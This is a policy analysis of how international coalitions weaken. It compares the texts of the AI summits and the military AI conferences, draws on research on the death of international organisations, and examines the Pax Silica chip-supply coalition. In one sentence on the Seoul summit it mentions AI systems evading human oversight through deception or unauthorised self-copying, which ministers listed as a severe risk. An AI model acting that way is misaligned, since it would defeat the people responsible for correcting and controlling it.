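Attendance can be a misleading guide to a summit's performance. The United States boycotted the G20's November 2025 summit in Johannesburg, yet *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit* (Kirton, 2025) ranked it 11th of 20 and gave it a B, the group's average grade. That grade is for the summit itself, which is a separate matter from whether members keep its promises.

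No single sign is enough to show that a coalition is weakening, and most innocent explanations can be checked by a particular date, such as when a transition ends, a new mandate gets a vote, or a slow promise should show partial progress. It is reasonable to ask the member or the chair for that date and look again when it arrives. If the date passes and the explanation is still the same, the coalition is probably weakening. A second postponement of a rule should worry members much more than the first, particularly when it is followed by something that has the same effect as a third, as happened with the EU's market-risk rules.

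## Comparing successive declarations: the AI summits and the military AI conferences

A coalition that adopts a new declaration every year or so leaves a public record of what its members were willing to promise. The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, have produced four rounds of texts, and the conferences on responsible military AI have produced three. In the summit texts, the commitments on severe risks disappeared while the number of signatories tripled. The military texts stayed on the same subject and became more specific, but the 2026 text had fewer signatories.

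### How to read a series of texts

1. Collect everything the governments adopted at the meeting. The Seoul summit produced three documents, and in Paris Britain refused the main statement but signed others on sustainability and cybersecurity.
2. Note the subject of each text, and any subject from the previous text that has gone.
3. Copy out the main verb of each promise. In rough order of strength, governments "commit" or "resolve" to do something, "plan" or "aim" to do it, "recognise" that it matters, or merely "take note" of it.
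4. List every task that has a date or a named body to carry it out, and look in the next text for the result.
5. Record who signed, who attended without signing, and what reasons they gave.

Researchers can automate part of the comparison when there are many documents. Golpayegani and colleagues studied 13 AI governance texts from bodies such as the EU and the OECD. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand, a topic model (software that groups sentences by their vocabulary) covered all 13, and the team combined the results into 157 concepts. Such software finds subjects well, but it can easily miss the difference between resolving to support a network and taking note of one. The summit declarations are only a few pages each, so reading them is better.

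It is also important to read the text itself rather than the host's account of it. After the Seoul summit, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* announced that countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. In the statement, however, ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" on thresholds "with the ambition of developing proposals". A reader who relied on the press release would later mistake a missed ambition for a broken promise.

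### The four AI summits

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Risks of the most advanced AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Access, sustainability, open and trustworthy AI | Access, growth, skills, science and energy |
| Severe risks | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks", with examples | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
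| Typical wording | "We resolve to" | "We plan to" | A list of shared priorities | "We take note of" |
| Joint task on severe risks | A shared research agenda, no date | Threshold proposals before the Paris summit | None | None |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | About 60 | 87 countries and two organisations |
| Notable absences | – | China | United States, United Kingdom | – |

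The Seoul column describes the ministers' statement. Ten countries and the EU also signed a leaders' declaration there. The New Delhi count comes from an early list, and a few more signatories joined later.

### What happened to the language on severe risks

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains the strongest phrase in the series. Its signatories, including the United States, China and India, saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and wrote "we resolve to" four times. But they promised little that anyone could check. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own national policies.

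*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, reproduces all three Seoul texts, which replace "catastrophic" with "severe". The Seoul ministers were more precise despite the milder adjective, so the change was not a retreat. They described two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks: giving meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance through deception or by a system copying itself without permission. They also agreed to have proposals on thresholds ready before the next summit.

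The agenda had already begun to widen in Seoul, where the leaders put innovation and inclusivity beside safety and the ministers added paragraphs on small firms, energy use and education. The Seoul text had the most exact commitments on risk and was also the first to cover many other topics, so it is hard to blame the later losses on the wider agenda alone.

By the Paris summit the subject had changed, as the title of the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) suggests. "Safe" was only one of several qualities the signatories wanted AI to have, along with "open", "ethical" and others. They commended the first two summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not mention weapons, loss of oversight or thresholds. The Seoul deadline passed without governments publicly abandoning it, and the statement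 did not mention it.

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest, with a clause saying that it remains important to understand "the potential security aspects".

### Why the United States and Britain refused the Paris text

The two governments seem to have refused the same text for different reasons. The British government told the BBC that it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Five months later, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) gave the same explanation in nearly the same words in a letter to another member of the House of Lords.

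The United States gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette. It had reportedly objected to the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI" (Alliance News, *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit*). Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

Some doubted the British account. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with. A trade body for British AI firms welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

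Britain's conduct a year later makes its explanation harder to accept in full. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has less on national security than critics of the Paris text wanted and is no clearer on governance. If those were its real objections, it should have refused again. Perhaps standing apart had become politically harder, or ministers no longer thought the text important enough to refuse. American conduct is easier to explain, because the New Delhi declaration omits the words "sustainable" and "inclusive" and endorses "industry-led voluntary measures".

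### What the New Delhi signatories agreed to

The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes the United States, China, Britain, Russia, Iran and Israel. Of the 28 countries represented at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Turkey are missing. Counts vary with the date. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 at the close, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91.

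These signatories agreed to almost nothing. They "take note" of six initiatives, including a charter on access to AI resources, a platform for sharing successful uses of AI, and principles for retraining workers. In UN practice, that phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The participants' only promise about future conduct is that they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, while respecting national sovereignty. Outsiders could not measure whether a government had kept that promise, and a government that did nothing further would fully comply with it.

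The negotiators had settled the substance of the declaration before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, differs from the adopted text in little more than grammar, so the summit meeting itself cannot have caused the text's weakness. An analyst would need earlier drafts to find out which government removed what.

The low demands were deliberate, and there is a case for them. India wanted countries that do not build advanced models to have a stake in the discussion, and affordable access to computing power matters more to most of them than a threshold for models they will never train. A declaration that both the United States and China will sign also keeps communication open between them. But the signatures are weak evidence of cohesion, because no country had to give anything up to sign.

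### The network of AI safety institutes

Some of the more demanding work had never depended on the full membership. On the second day at Bletchley, ten countries and the EU met separately with ten technology companies to discuss testing models for safety (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). China was not in the group. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, along with a statement of intent that set out an ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety.

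The network's members are mostly AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study how to test them. Britain set up the first in 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that by early 2025 the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada also had one or something similar. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Kenya and South Korea also taking part.

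The institutes and their network then began to drop the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The New Delhi signatories took note of an "International Network of AI for Science Institutions", which is a separate body for connecting researchers who use AI.

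A new name can mark a loss of purpose, but it can also protect work that has become politically awkward. The members' output shows which has happened. By July 2025 they had run three joint testing exercises, in which several institutes ran the same kinds of tests and compared the results. The third covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. These exercises help the institutes learn how much a score depends on the language or the test settings, which they need to know before they can rely on one another's results.

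Agreeing on test methods is largely a coordination problem, so this work can probably last without a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which such a network would oversee audits and could pause the development of a dangerous model, but members have given the existing network a limited job with no such power. Its tests also could not yet support such decisions, since Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

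### The conferences on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, compares the three texts from these conferences.

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
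|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Endorsing states | More than 50 | More than 60 | 35 at the close, 45 later |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not |
| China | Endorsed | Did not | Did not |

The number of states endorsing the A Coruña declaration rose after the meeting. RSIS counted 40 in late February, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since listed 45. Comparing one conference's closing figure with a later figure for another will therefore exaggerate the change. Even so, 45 is well below both the Seoul total and the 85 states that attended A Coruña.

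The subject stayed the same throughout, and the latest text is the most specific on most points. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*, a Reuters report, describes 20 principles. They include human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing, and training for operators. States would also share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security".

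The A Coruña text omits the Seoul blueprint's emphasis on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. RSIS finds this unsurprising, because every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. Three of them, Britain, France and Pakistan, are among the 45. A commission set up through REAIM had recommended a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts, but the states adopted neither.

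Delegates and advisers, not the governments that stayed out, have given most of the explanations for the low turnout. Several attendees told Reuters that uncertainty about US-European relations had made some countries reluctant to sign joint texts. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

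Afina's comment is the most direct evidence here that a coalition loses members when it asks for more, but it is one adviser's view, and the quarrel between Washington and Europe could explain some of the same absences. The conference also took place later than planned, and RSIS thinks it lost momentum as a result.

No host had been announced for a fourth conference when the A Coruña conference ended. The Netherlands and South Korea have meanwhile sponsored resolutions on military AI at the UN General Assembly, and the second called for a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026. States could continue discussing military AI at the UN if REAIM stops, but the UN includes all the states that would not sign in A Coruña, so it seems an unlikely place to go further.

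### Did the summit commitments thin out or move elsewhere?

On one reading, the AI summits gave up safety commitments to gain more signatures, a familiar trade-off between breadth and depth. The declarations fit this reading well. Governments first resolved to plan and later only took note, the only joint deadline on severe risks lapsed without mention, and the United States and China both signed again only when the text committed them to nothing.

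The other reading is that the summits became a general forum on AI, as most of the world wanted, while specialists carried on with the technical work in smaller groups. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, called the Paris declaration a "welcome shift" away from the earlier focus on AI safety, though it faulted the summit on other grounds. The separate testing group at Bletchley and the continuing work of the institutes also support this reading.

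The two can be tested against each other by asking where each abandoned task went.

- **The scientific report.** Ministers in Seoul looked forward to a final version before Paris. It appeared in January 2025, with contributions from 33 countries, and a second edition followed in February 2026. This work did not suffer.
- **Joint testing.** The institutes took it on, with fewer countries and without China.
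- **Safety policies of companies.** Sixteen firms promised in Seoul to publish frameworks for measuring and managing severe risks, if they had not already done so. The promise was theirs, so weaker government texts did not cancel it.
- **Shared thresholds.** No government body seems to have picked these up. Companies set their own, and the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. But that is a measure of size in one jurisdiction's law. The Seoul ministers wanted to agree which capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards.

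The scientific work moved, but the thresholds were lost. They were the most demanding item, because a government that agreed to one would have had to explain what it would do when one of its own companies crossed it. Losing them is dilution, even though much useful work survived.

Breadth alone does not explain the loss. At Bletchley, China and 27 other very different countries signed the "catastrophic" language. The severe-risk commitments disappeared in Paris, when the number of signatories had only doubled, and the United States still did not sign the weaker text. Between Seoul and Paris, the American administration had changed and a new host had chosen the agenda. With only four texts, each from a different host, nobody can separate these causes with much confidence.

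Some governments also remain concerned about severe risks. In September 2026, 22 countries called for AI to remain under human control, for common standards, and for sharing information about serious safety incidents, according to Executive Digest's *22 países querem inteligência artificial ‘sob controlo humano’* (2026). A group of 22 countries that agree on the problem may achieve more than 89 that do not, but the 22 did not include the United States or China, which are home to most of the companies that build the leading models.

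### What comes next

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists two priorities for the Geneva summit: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*.

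The summits now also compete for governments' attention with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, as Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported. The Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to start that dialogue, so it is one promise from the series that governments have kept.

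The word "safe" returns in the Swiss priorities, but this is a small change, and the word was in the Paris text too. A joint task on the most advanced models, with a date and a named body to do it, would be much more significant. It would be the first such task since Seoul and, if China signed, the first that China had joined.

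## Deciding what to do once a coalition has weakened

Members that still care about a weakened coalition can renew its promises, form a smaller group inside it that cooperates more closely, give it a new task, replace it, leave it inactive or close it. Governments probably choose renewal too often, because a new declaration is quick and offends nobody. The right choice depends on why the coalition weakened.

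### Matching the response to the cause

In *The Death of Major International Organizations*, Dijkstra and Debre (2022) divide the troubles of international bodies into two kinds. Either states no longer need the cooperation, or they still need it and the body fails to provide it. Choosing a response for a technology coalition requires finer distinctions, because the second kind can mean that ministries are short of staff or that one member keeps objecting.

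| Cause | How to recognise it | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries lack people or money | They accept help when others offer it | Renewed promises, with funds and dates |
| Some governments have lost interest | They decline help while others carry on | A smaller, deeper group |
| One member blocks decisions | Proposals with wide support keep failing | Action by the willing, or a replacement |
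| The problem has gone or changed | Nobody would found the coalition today | A new task, or closure |
| Governments are quarrelling but expect to need one another later | Officials still take each other's calls | Idling, with a date to look again |

### Renewing the promises, or going deeper with fewer members

Renewing an agreement can also help show why the coalition has weakened. If the new text keeps the old promise but adds a budget, a date and an action that others can observe, a government that is only short of staff will ask for help or more time. One that welcomes the old wording but resists every addition has probably lost interest, and the other members can stop waiting for it.

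The states that still contribute can then do more among themselves. In the ten-state example, after seven states have stopped contributing, the other three net 1 each and all ten together net 45. If those three each do twice as much at twice the cost, each gets 12 at a cost of 10, netting 2, and the total doubles to 90. The seven idle states collect 84 of that 90, so the three have good reason to keep some benefits to themselves, such as warnings about suspicious buyers.

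Doubling suits shared research funding better than a control list, which a single outside seller can undo.

An inner group also leaves the wider coalition in place, so a government that changes its mind can return to it. The AI safety institutes have worked as an inner group alongside the summits.

### The risk that members leave

Members often settle for a vague renewal because they fear that a stricter one will make a member leave and that others will follow. The best evidence on how dangerous an exit is comes from *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), which covers 532 formal organisations from 1909 to 2014. It counts an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, held no plenary meeting for ten years or lost its secretariat, unless another body had taken it over. By that definition, 136 died.

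They then estimated how a member's announced exit changed an organisation's risk of death the following year, controlling for the organisation's region, field and size, and for the world wars. An exit by an average member made no measurable difference, and neither did several exits at once. Only 7 percent of the deaths came after a withdrawal.

The effect depended on who left. After a founding member announced its exit, an organisation's risk of death was about five times higher. That is still a small risk, since only about 0.7 percent of organisations died in an average year. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1.4 to about 20 times. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that a founder's exit may be a symptom of an organisation's decline rather than its cause. States left the Warsaw Pact because the Cold War was ending, which also ended the Pact.

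Organisations had a lower risk of death after an economically powerful member left, which surprised the researchers. The estimate is so extreme that it almost certainly arises because no organisation died in the year after such an exit. Over a longer period, 5 of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member died. Organisations also fared better when the departed state returned, as happened after 40 percent of withdrawals, but a state can rejoin only an organisation that still exists.

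The United States announced in 1995 that it would leave the UN Industrial Development Organization, which lost a quarter of its budget. The organisation cut staff and restructured. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of these reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. By contrast, Australia produced about 30 percent of the world's bauxite, the ore for aluminium, when it announced in 1991 that it was leaving the International Bauxite Association. The association struggled without its largest producer, and the remaining members eventually dissolved it.

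Nobody could replace Australian bauxite the way other donors could replace American money. A technology coalition can therefore press most of its members quite hard, but it should be much more careful with a state that makes something the others cannot. It also has to watch a leading state that does all the organising, as Washington did for the Clean Network.

### Changing the task or replacing the body

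In theory, international organisations are likely to outlast their usefulness, because members can put their staff and habits to other uses, new organisations are hard to negotiate, and officials look for new work or fight for their jobs. Dijkstra and Debre looked for major organisations that had died anyway. They counted an organisation as major if it had at least half the world's states as members, strong powers such as a court, or at least 50 staff. In the dataset they started from, 10 percent of the 153 major organisations had died, compared with 33 percent of the smaller ones. After checking the records, they listed 21 major organisations that had died, though they concede that some cases are borderline. One of the 21, a commission on pollution in the river Moselle, still has a working secretariat.

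Two of the cases suggest that a weakened coalition can realistically take on a new task if what it has already built is useful for that task. NATO took on crisis management after the Cold War because its command structure and joint procedures were useful for more than defending against the Soviet Union. The International Refugee Organization, founded in 1946, mainly had refugee camps in Western Europe, and as these emptied, they were of little use for refugees elsewhere. A technology coalition should check which of its resources could serve another purpose. A list of chip thresholds serves only one, but licensing officers who know and trust their foreign counterparts could move on to drones or gene-synthesis machines.

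Replacing a coalition makes sense when its membership or rules are the obstacle. The League of Nations had expelled the Soviet Union in 1939, and the United States had never joined, so the wartime allies negotiated the United Nations from scratch, although reforming the League might have looked easier. League officials had no assigned seats at the UN's founding conference in San Francisco in 1945, but about 200 League staff later worked for the UN, which also took over the League's buildings in Geneva.

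Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied what happened to 150 organisations. By 2014, 36 had died, members had replaced 16, existing bodies had absorbed 9, and 89 were still alive. Death and replacement had different causes. After 1945, organisations with more than 50 staff had about a tenth of the risk of dying that smaller ones had. Over the whole period since 1815, they had about a quarter of the risk. Replacement was more likely where the organisation had weak powers and where its members voted differently from one another in the UN General Assembly. There were too few cases of absorption to draw reliable conclusions about it.

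Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that a large staff may simply be a sign that powerful states care about an organization. Even so, both results are unfavorable for technology coalitions, which have few staff to defend them (the Wassenaar Arrangement has 13), little formal power, and members that often disagree. If a government wants one to survive, it will have to assign its own officials to the work.

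A coalition with weak powers is easy to replace. The founders of a new one need only one another's agreement, so they can get around a member that blocks reform, which is the appeal of "Wassenaar minus one". But if too few states join the new coalition, the membership could end up split between the two. It is safer to agree on the successor before closing the old coalition, which CoCom's members failed to do.

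### Letting a coalition idle

Some scholars think an idle organisation can be useful later. An earlier draft by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, quotes Gray's argument that a single interested party can often revive an organisation if it has the political will and can work with a competent bureaucracy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, many people thought the International Monetary Fund had outlived its usefulness, but its staff then gave it a new role in managing the crisis.

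On the other hand, an idle body may take the place of one that would work. Dijkstra and Debre cite research showing that states tend to keep an institution they dislike as long as its results stay above some minimum. A declaration can lower that minimum, since a minister can point to it when asked what the government is doing.

The evidence for revival is weaker than it appears. Gray codes the Arab Maghreb Union as having recovered in 2013, but Dijkstra and Debre classify it as dead because its members have held no plenary since 2007, although its secretariat still exists. The IMF had money and expert staff throughout its quiet years, which a dormant declaration does not. Within a few years, most of the officials who knew one another through the declaration will also have changed jobs.

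Idling therefore makes sense mainly for a coalition whose contacts are valuable and easy to maintain. Members would need to update the list of contacts, hold at least one call a year, and write down what event would restart the work. They should ask whether the coalition's existence is keeping any government from pursuing a better arrangement. If so, they should close the coalition.

### Closing it, and keeping what is useful

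When a large organisation closes, other institutions usually take over at least some of its work. The fear of losing that work, which is one reason governments hesitate to close a body, is therefore mostly unfounded for large organisations. Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, studied 26 major organisations that ended. Other institutions fully replaced 9 of them and took over parts of 12 more, and the other 5 disappeared entirely. For example, the EU took over two agencies from the Western European Union, a defence body, and modelled its own security institutions on it.

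A coalition without staff or buildings has less to hand over than one with them, and nobody has a legal duty to preserve it. Before closing it, its members should decide who will keep the technical definitions and the contact list, and which joint projects will continue under another name. Little is then lost when the coalition closes, and governments can no longer cite it as proof that they are acting.

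### Review dates and expiry clauses

A review date obliges members to discuss the coalition, but the coalition continues if they then do nothing. Under an expiry clause, it ends unless they act. The default matters a great deal because members of a weakening coalition are likely to do nothing. Informal bodies in particular seldom end on their own. Vabulas and Snidal, in a study cited by Debre and Dijkstra, call them "remarkably durable".

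Expiry is rare, accounting for only four of the endings that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted. Debre and Dijkstra found that clauses on amendment, expiry or withdrawal made no significant difference to survival, but this is a poor test of expiry dates. They scored a treaty the same whether it had an expiry date or only an amendment procedure, and about three-quarters of the treaties had such clauses, so there was little to compare. Survival is also an odd measure for a clause meant to end bodies that nobody needs.

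An expiry date can reveal that a coalition is losing support, as it did for the International Tin Council, which tried to keep the price of tin stable. Its treaty ran out in 1982. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the United States and Brazil did not sign the next one, so they left without having to withdraw. The others carried on with the same task, although demand was falling and producers outside the Council were selling more. By 1985 the Council could no longer hold up the price, and it ended in 1990. The remaining members had three years' warning before the collapse but did not act on it. The expiry date had also made it easier for doubters to leave.

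The International Refugee Organization's fixed end date kept it from lingering after it was no longer useful, but did not ensure that its successor was adequate. It was temporary from the start and closed in 1952, after helping about 1.5 million people. Its international staff fell from nearly 2,900 in 1949 to 677 at the end of 1951. The United States, which had paid more than half the cost, wanted it closed. But refugees elsewhere still needed help, and the UN's new High Commissioner for Refugees began with a budget of $300,000 and no money for operations, though the office later grew well beyond that.

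A non-binding coalition can let its agreement expire more easily than a treaty body can, since its members need not decide jointly to renew it. The text can lapse on a fixed date, and the states that sign the next one become the members. This prevents a hostile member from vetoing renewal and removes governments that have stopped contributing without expelling them. If each government must also publish what it did in the last period to sign again, renewal becomes a check on whether members kept their commitments.

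The drawback of regular renewal is that a state nobody can replace can demand concessions each time. A long interval between renewals, perhaps four or five years with a review halfway through, limits this. It would also be sensible to set the renewal date about a year after an expected election in the leading state. By then a new government will have its officials in place, and it will have to decide openly whether to continue.

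## Applying the steps to Pax Silica, December 2025 to December 2026

Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", is a US-led coalition that aims to make its members less dependent on a few suppliers for the critical minerals, chips, data centres and energy that AI needs, and for the networks and ports that connect them. Members mostly have China in mind, though neither of the coalition's two main declarations names it. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed the coalition and convenes its meetings. Seven governments signed the founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. By early December 2026 the coalition had held two summits and a retreat, and its signatories had more than tripled in number.

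### What the signatories promised

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is less than two pages long. Its signatories "believe" in mobilising private industry, "encourage" partnerships, "support" a trusted group of AI suppliers and "intend" to strengthen cooperation. They come closest to a promise when they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, and that they intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices. The text contains no dates, named tasks, budget or review.

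The governments did not define access for trusted partners or cooperation on enforcement specifically enough for an outsider to score either one. They could have defined access as, for example, answering a member's application for advanced chips within 60 days, and cooperation as officials in two countries investigating the same suspicious buyer. Under the current text, a signatory that has done nothing since it signed has still kept to the agreement.

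A practical advantage of the Declaration is that it has no voting rule, so no member can hold up the others as Russia does in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and a few members can adopt a further text whenever they like. But it also has no procedure for admitting a state or for objecting to what another member does, which leaves most decisions to Washington. In January 2026, for example, the US ambassador in New Delhi announced that India would receive an invitation (Bhandari, 2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*).

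Washington also decides on its own exemptions. President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in the same week as the signing. In *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, Jeffrey Bean, an analyst at the think tank ORF America, describes this as one of several early causes for concern. The others he lists are a haphazard choice of partners, rushed preparation, and partners' low confidence that the United States would remain committed.

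### Counting the members

| When | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| February | India | 10 |
| March to May | Finland, Norway, Philippines, Sweden | 14 |
| Late June | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama, the EU and one more | 24 |
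| End of July | Italy | 25 |

Published counts of Pax Silica's signatories differ. For the June summit, Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gives 22, while Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, cites a Financial Times figure of 24. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the State Department named ten new signatories that week, which would bring the earlier 14 to 24 if the ten include the EU. Kertai (2026), in *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, counted 25 by mid-August, which is consistent with 24 in June if only Italy joined in between.

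Some of the confusion comes from counting governments that attended without signing. Bean's first essay lists the Netherlands among the original partners, though the Dutch signed six months later. Bean's second essay, *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, lists 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, but Taiwan takes part without signing. Some public lists also include El Salvador, Paraguay and Portugal, but there is room for only one of the three in the State Department's ten. The best-supported total is 25, and 27 is possible. Lithuania's foreign minister said in September that the country planned to join, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

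A larger figure, 35, is the number of countries that signed a separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement, at the June summit. They committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Kertai describes the statement's other aims as wider access to AI and stronger digital infrastructure. It has little to do with the supply of gallium or lithography machines, so an analyst can learn almost nothing about the supply-chain coalition from its list of signatories.

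### What India and the Gulf states wanted

India had a grievance over the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put it in a second tier of countries that could buy advanced chips only under licence. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, and the Declaration's language on access, which has no licensing condition, went further in India's favour. Access matters to India because the low-cost computing power it offers its developers runs on Nvidia and Google processors.

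Bhandari expected India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States, and urged Washington to assure partners that it would not withdraw technology arbitrarily. Three months later, in June 2026, Washington did something close to that. According to Simanjuntak (2026), a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, it restricted foreign access to Fable and Mythos 5, the most advanced models from the American company Anthropic, on national security grounds and without warning. It has since reversed the decision. India asked for reassurance that Washington would not do this again, and European leaders cited the episode as a reason to rely less on American models.

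India could hardly call this a breach, since the signatories had only said they would "endeavor" to provide access. But access was the main benefit of membership, and it was worth little at that point, when a member had to ask whether it could count on American technology.

The UAE had also resented its place in the second tier. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026), the UAE and Qatar bring cheap energy and sovereign capital, and at least three members have committed money through their sovereign wealth funds. The Gulf states probably want investment opportunities and the place in the American supply chain that the old tiers denied them. Public criticism inside either country is hard to find. Bhandari notes that the UAE has increasingly worked with China on its AI capacity, so it has an alternative to the United States, and Washington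 has reason to question its commitment.

By signing, Qatar also joined Israel in the same document, despite their hostile relations. Helberg presents this as a diplomatic achievement in its own right, and it may be one, but it also shows how little the text required of either country.

### What the Philippines wanted

Simanjuntak argues that signing makes the most sense for a state that gets something a bilateral deal cannot offer. For the Philippines, that benefit is an industrial zone of about 4,000 acres in New Clark City, north of Manila, where factories would process nickel and other minerals into materials for chips and AI hardware. Signing also suited Manila's foreign policy. In a 2026 survey by the research institute ISEAS, 76.8 percent of Philippine respondents said they would choose the United States over China if they had to.

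In Singapore, the only other Southeast Asian signatory, 66.3 percent chose China. Simanjuntak thinks Singapore signed to stay in favour with Washington, its security partner, without giving up much with Beijing. Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia have stayed out and negotiated binding trade agreements with the United States that include terms on critical minerals. They get much of the same investment and market access without declaring a side, so most of what Pax Silica offers is evidently available elsewhere.

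Philippine opponents of the zone fear that it will damage the environment and push farming and fishing communities off their land. Protesters in Manila in June objected to foreign corporations controlling the country's minerals. The climate activist Greta Thunberg joined the opposition in November, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). Officials also disagreed about which country's law would apply. In May the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site said that Washington had asked for the zone to operate under US law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff, and that Manila had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors.

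### What the Netherlands and the EU wanted

The Netherlands attended the first summit but declined to sign, despite repeated American invitations. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed on 23 June 2026, during a trip to Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act, a bill that could block some of ASML's sales to China. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports both events. According to Phoenix TV's *荷兰正式加入美方主导的所谓“硅和平”机制* (2026), Sjoerdsma said the two countries agreed on keeping sensitive technology from leaking but that cooperation had to be voluntary and equal. The two countries had not settled whether ASML could keep selling and servicing older machines in China.

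Given the timing, the Dutch may have signed as a goodwill gesture, hoping it would help with the bill. If so, it achieved little, because the bill moved into the annual defence act in December. The signature was non-binding, so Washington had nothing new to lose by pressing ahead.

The EU joined the same week. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) lists stronger supply chains, better coordination with allies and new business opportunities as expected gains. It also describes international cooperation as contributing to Europe's technological sovereignty. France disagreed sharply and called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report that Tao repeats in the Chinese party newspaper Global Times. The Commission answered such worries partly by confirming that the Declaration is not legally binding.

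### Whether the benefits reward contribution

A member of Pax Silica that signed and then did nothing would apparently receive as much in its second year as in its first. Signatories get "concierge" help with buying American AI products and don't have to contribute anything to keep it. The benefit to their own firms is limited. The Atlantic Council finds that non-American companies appear to be ineligible for the programme for exporting complete packages of American AI, though some in the industry had asked for it to include trusted foreign vendors.

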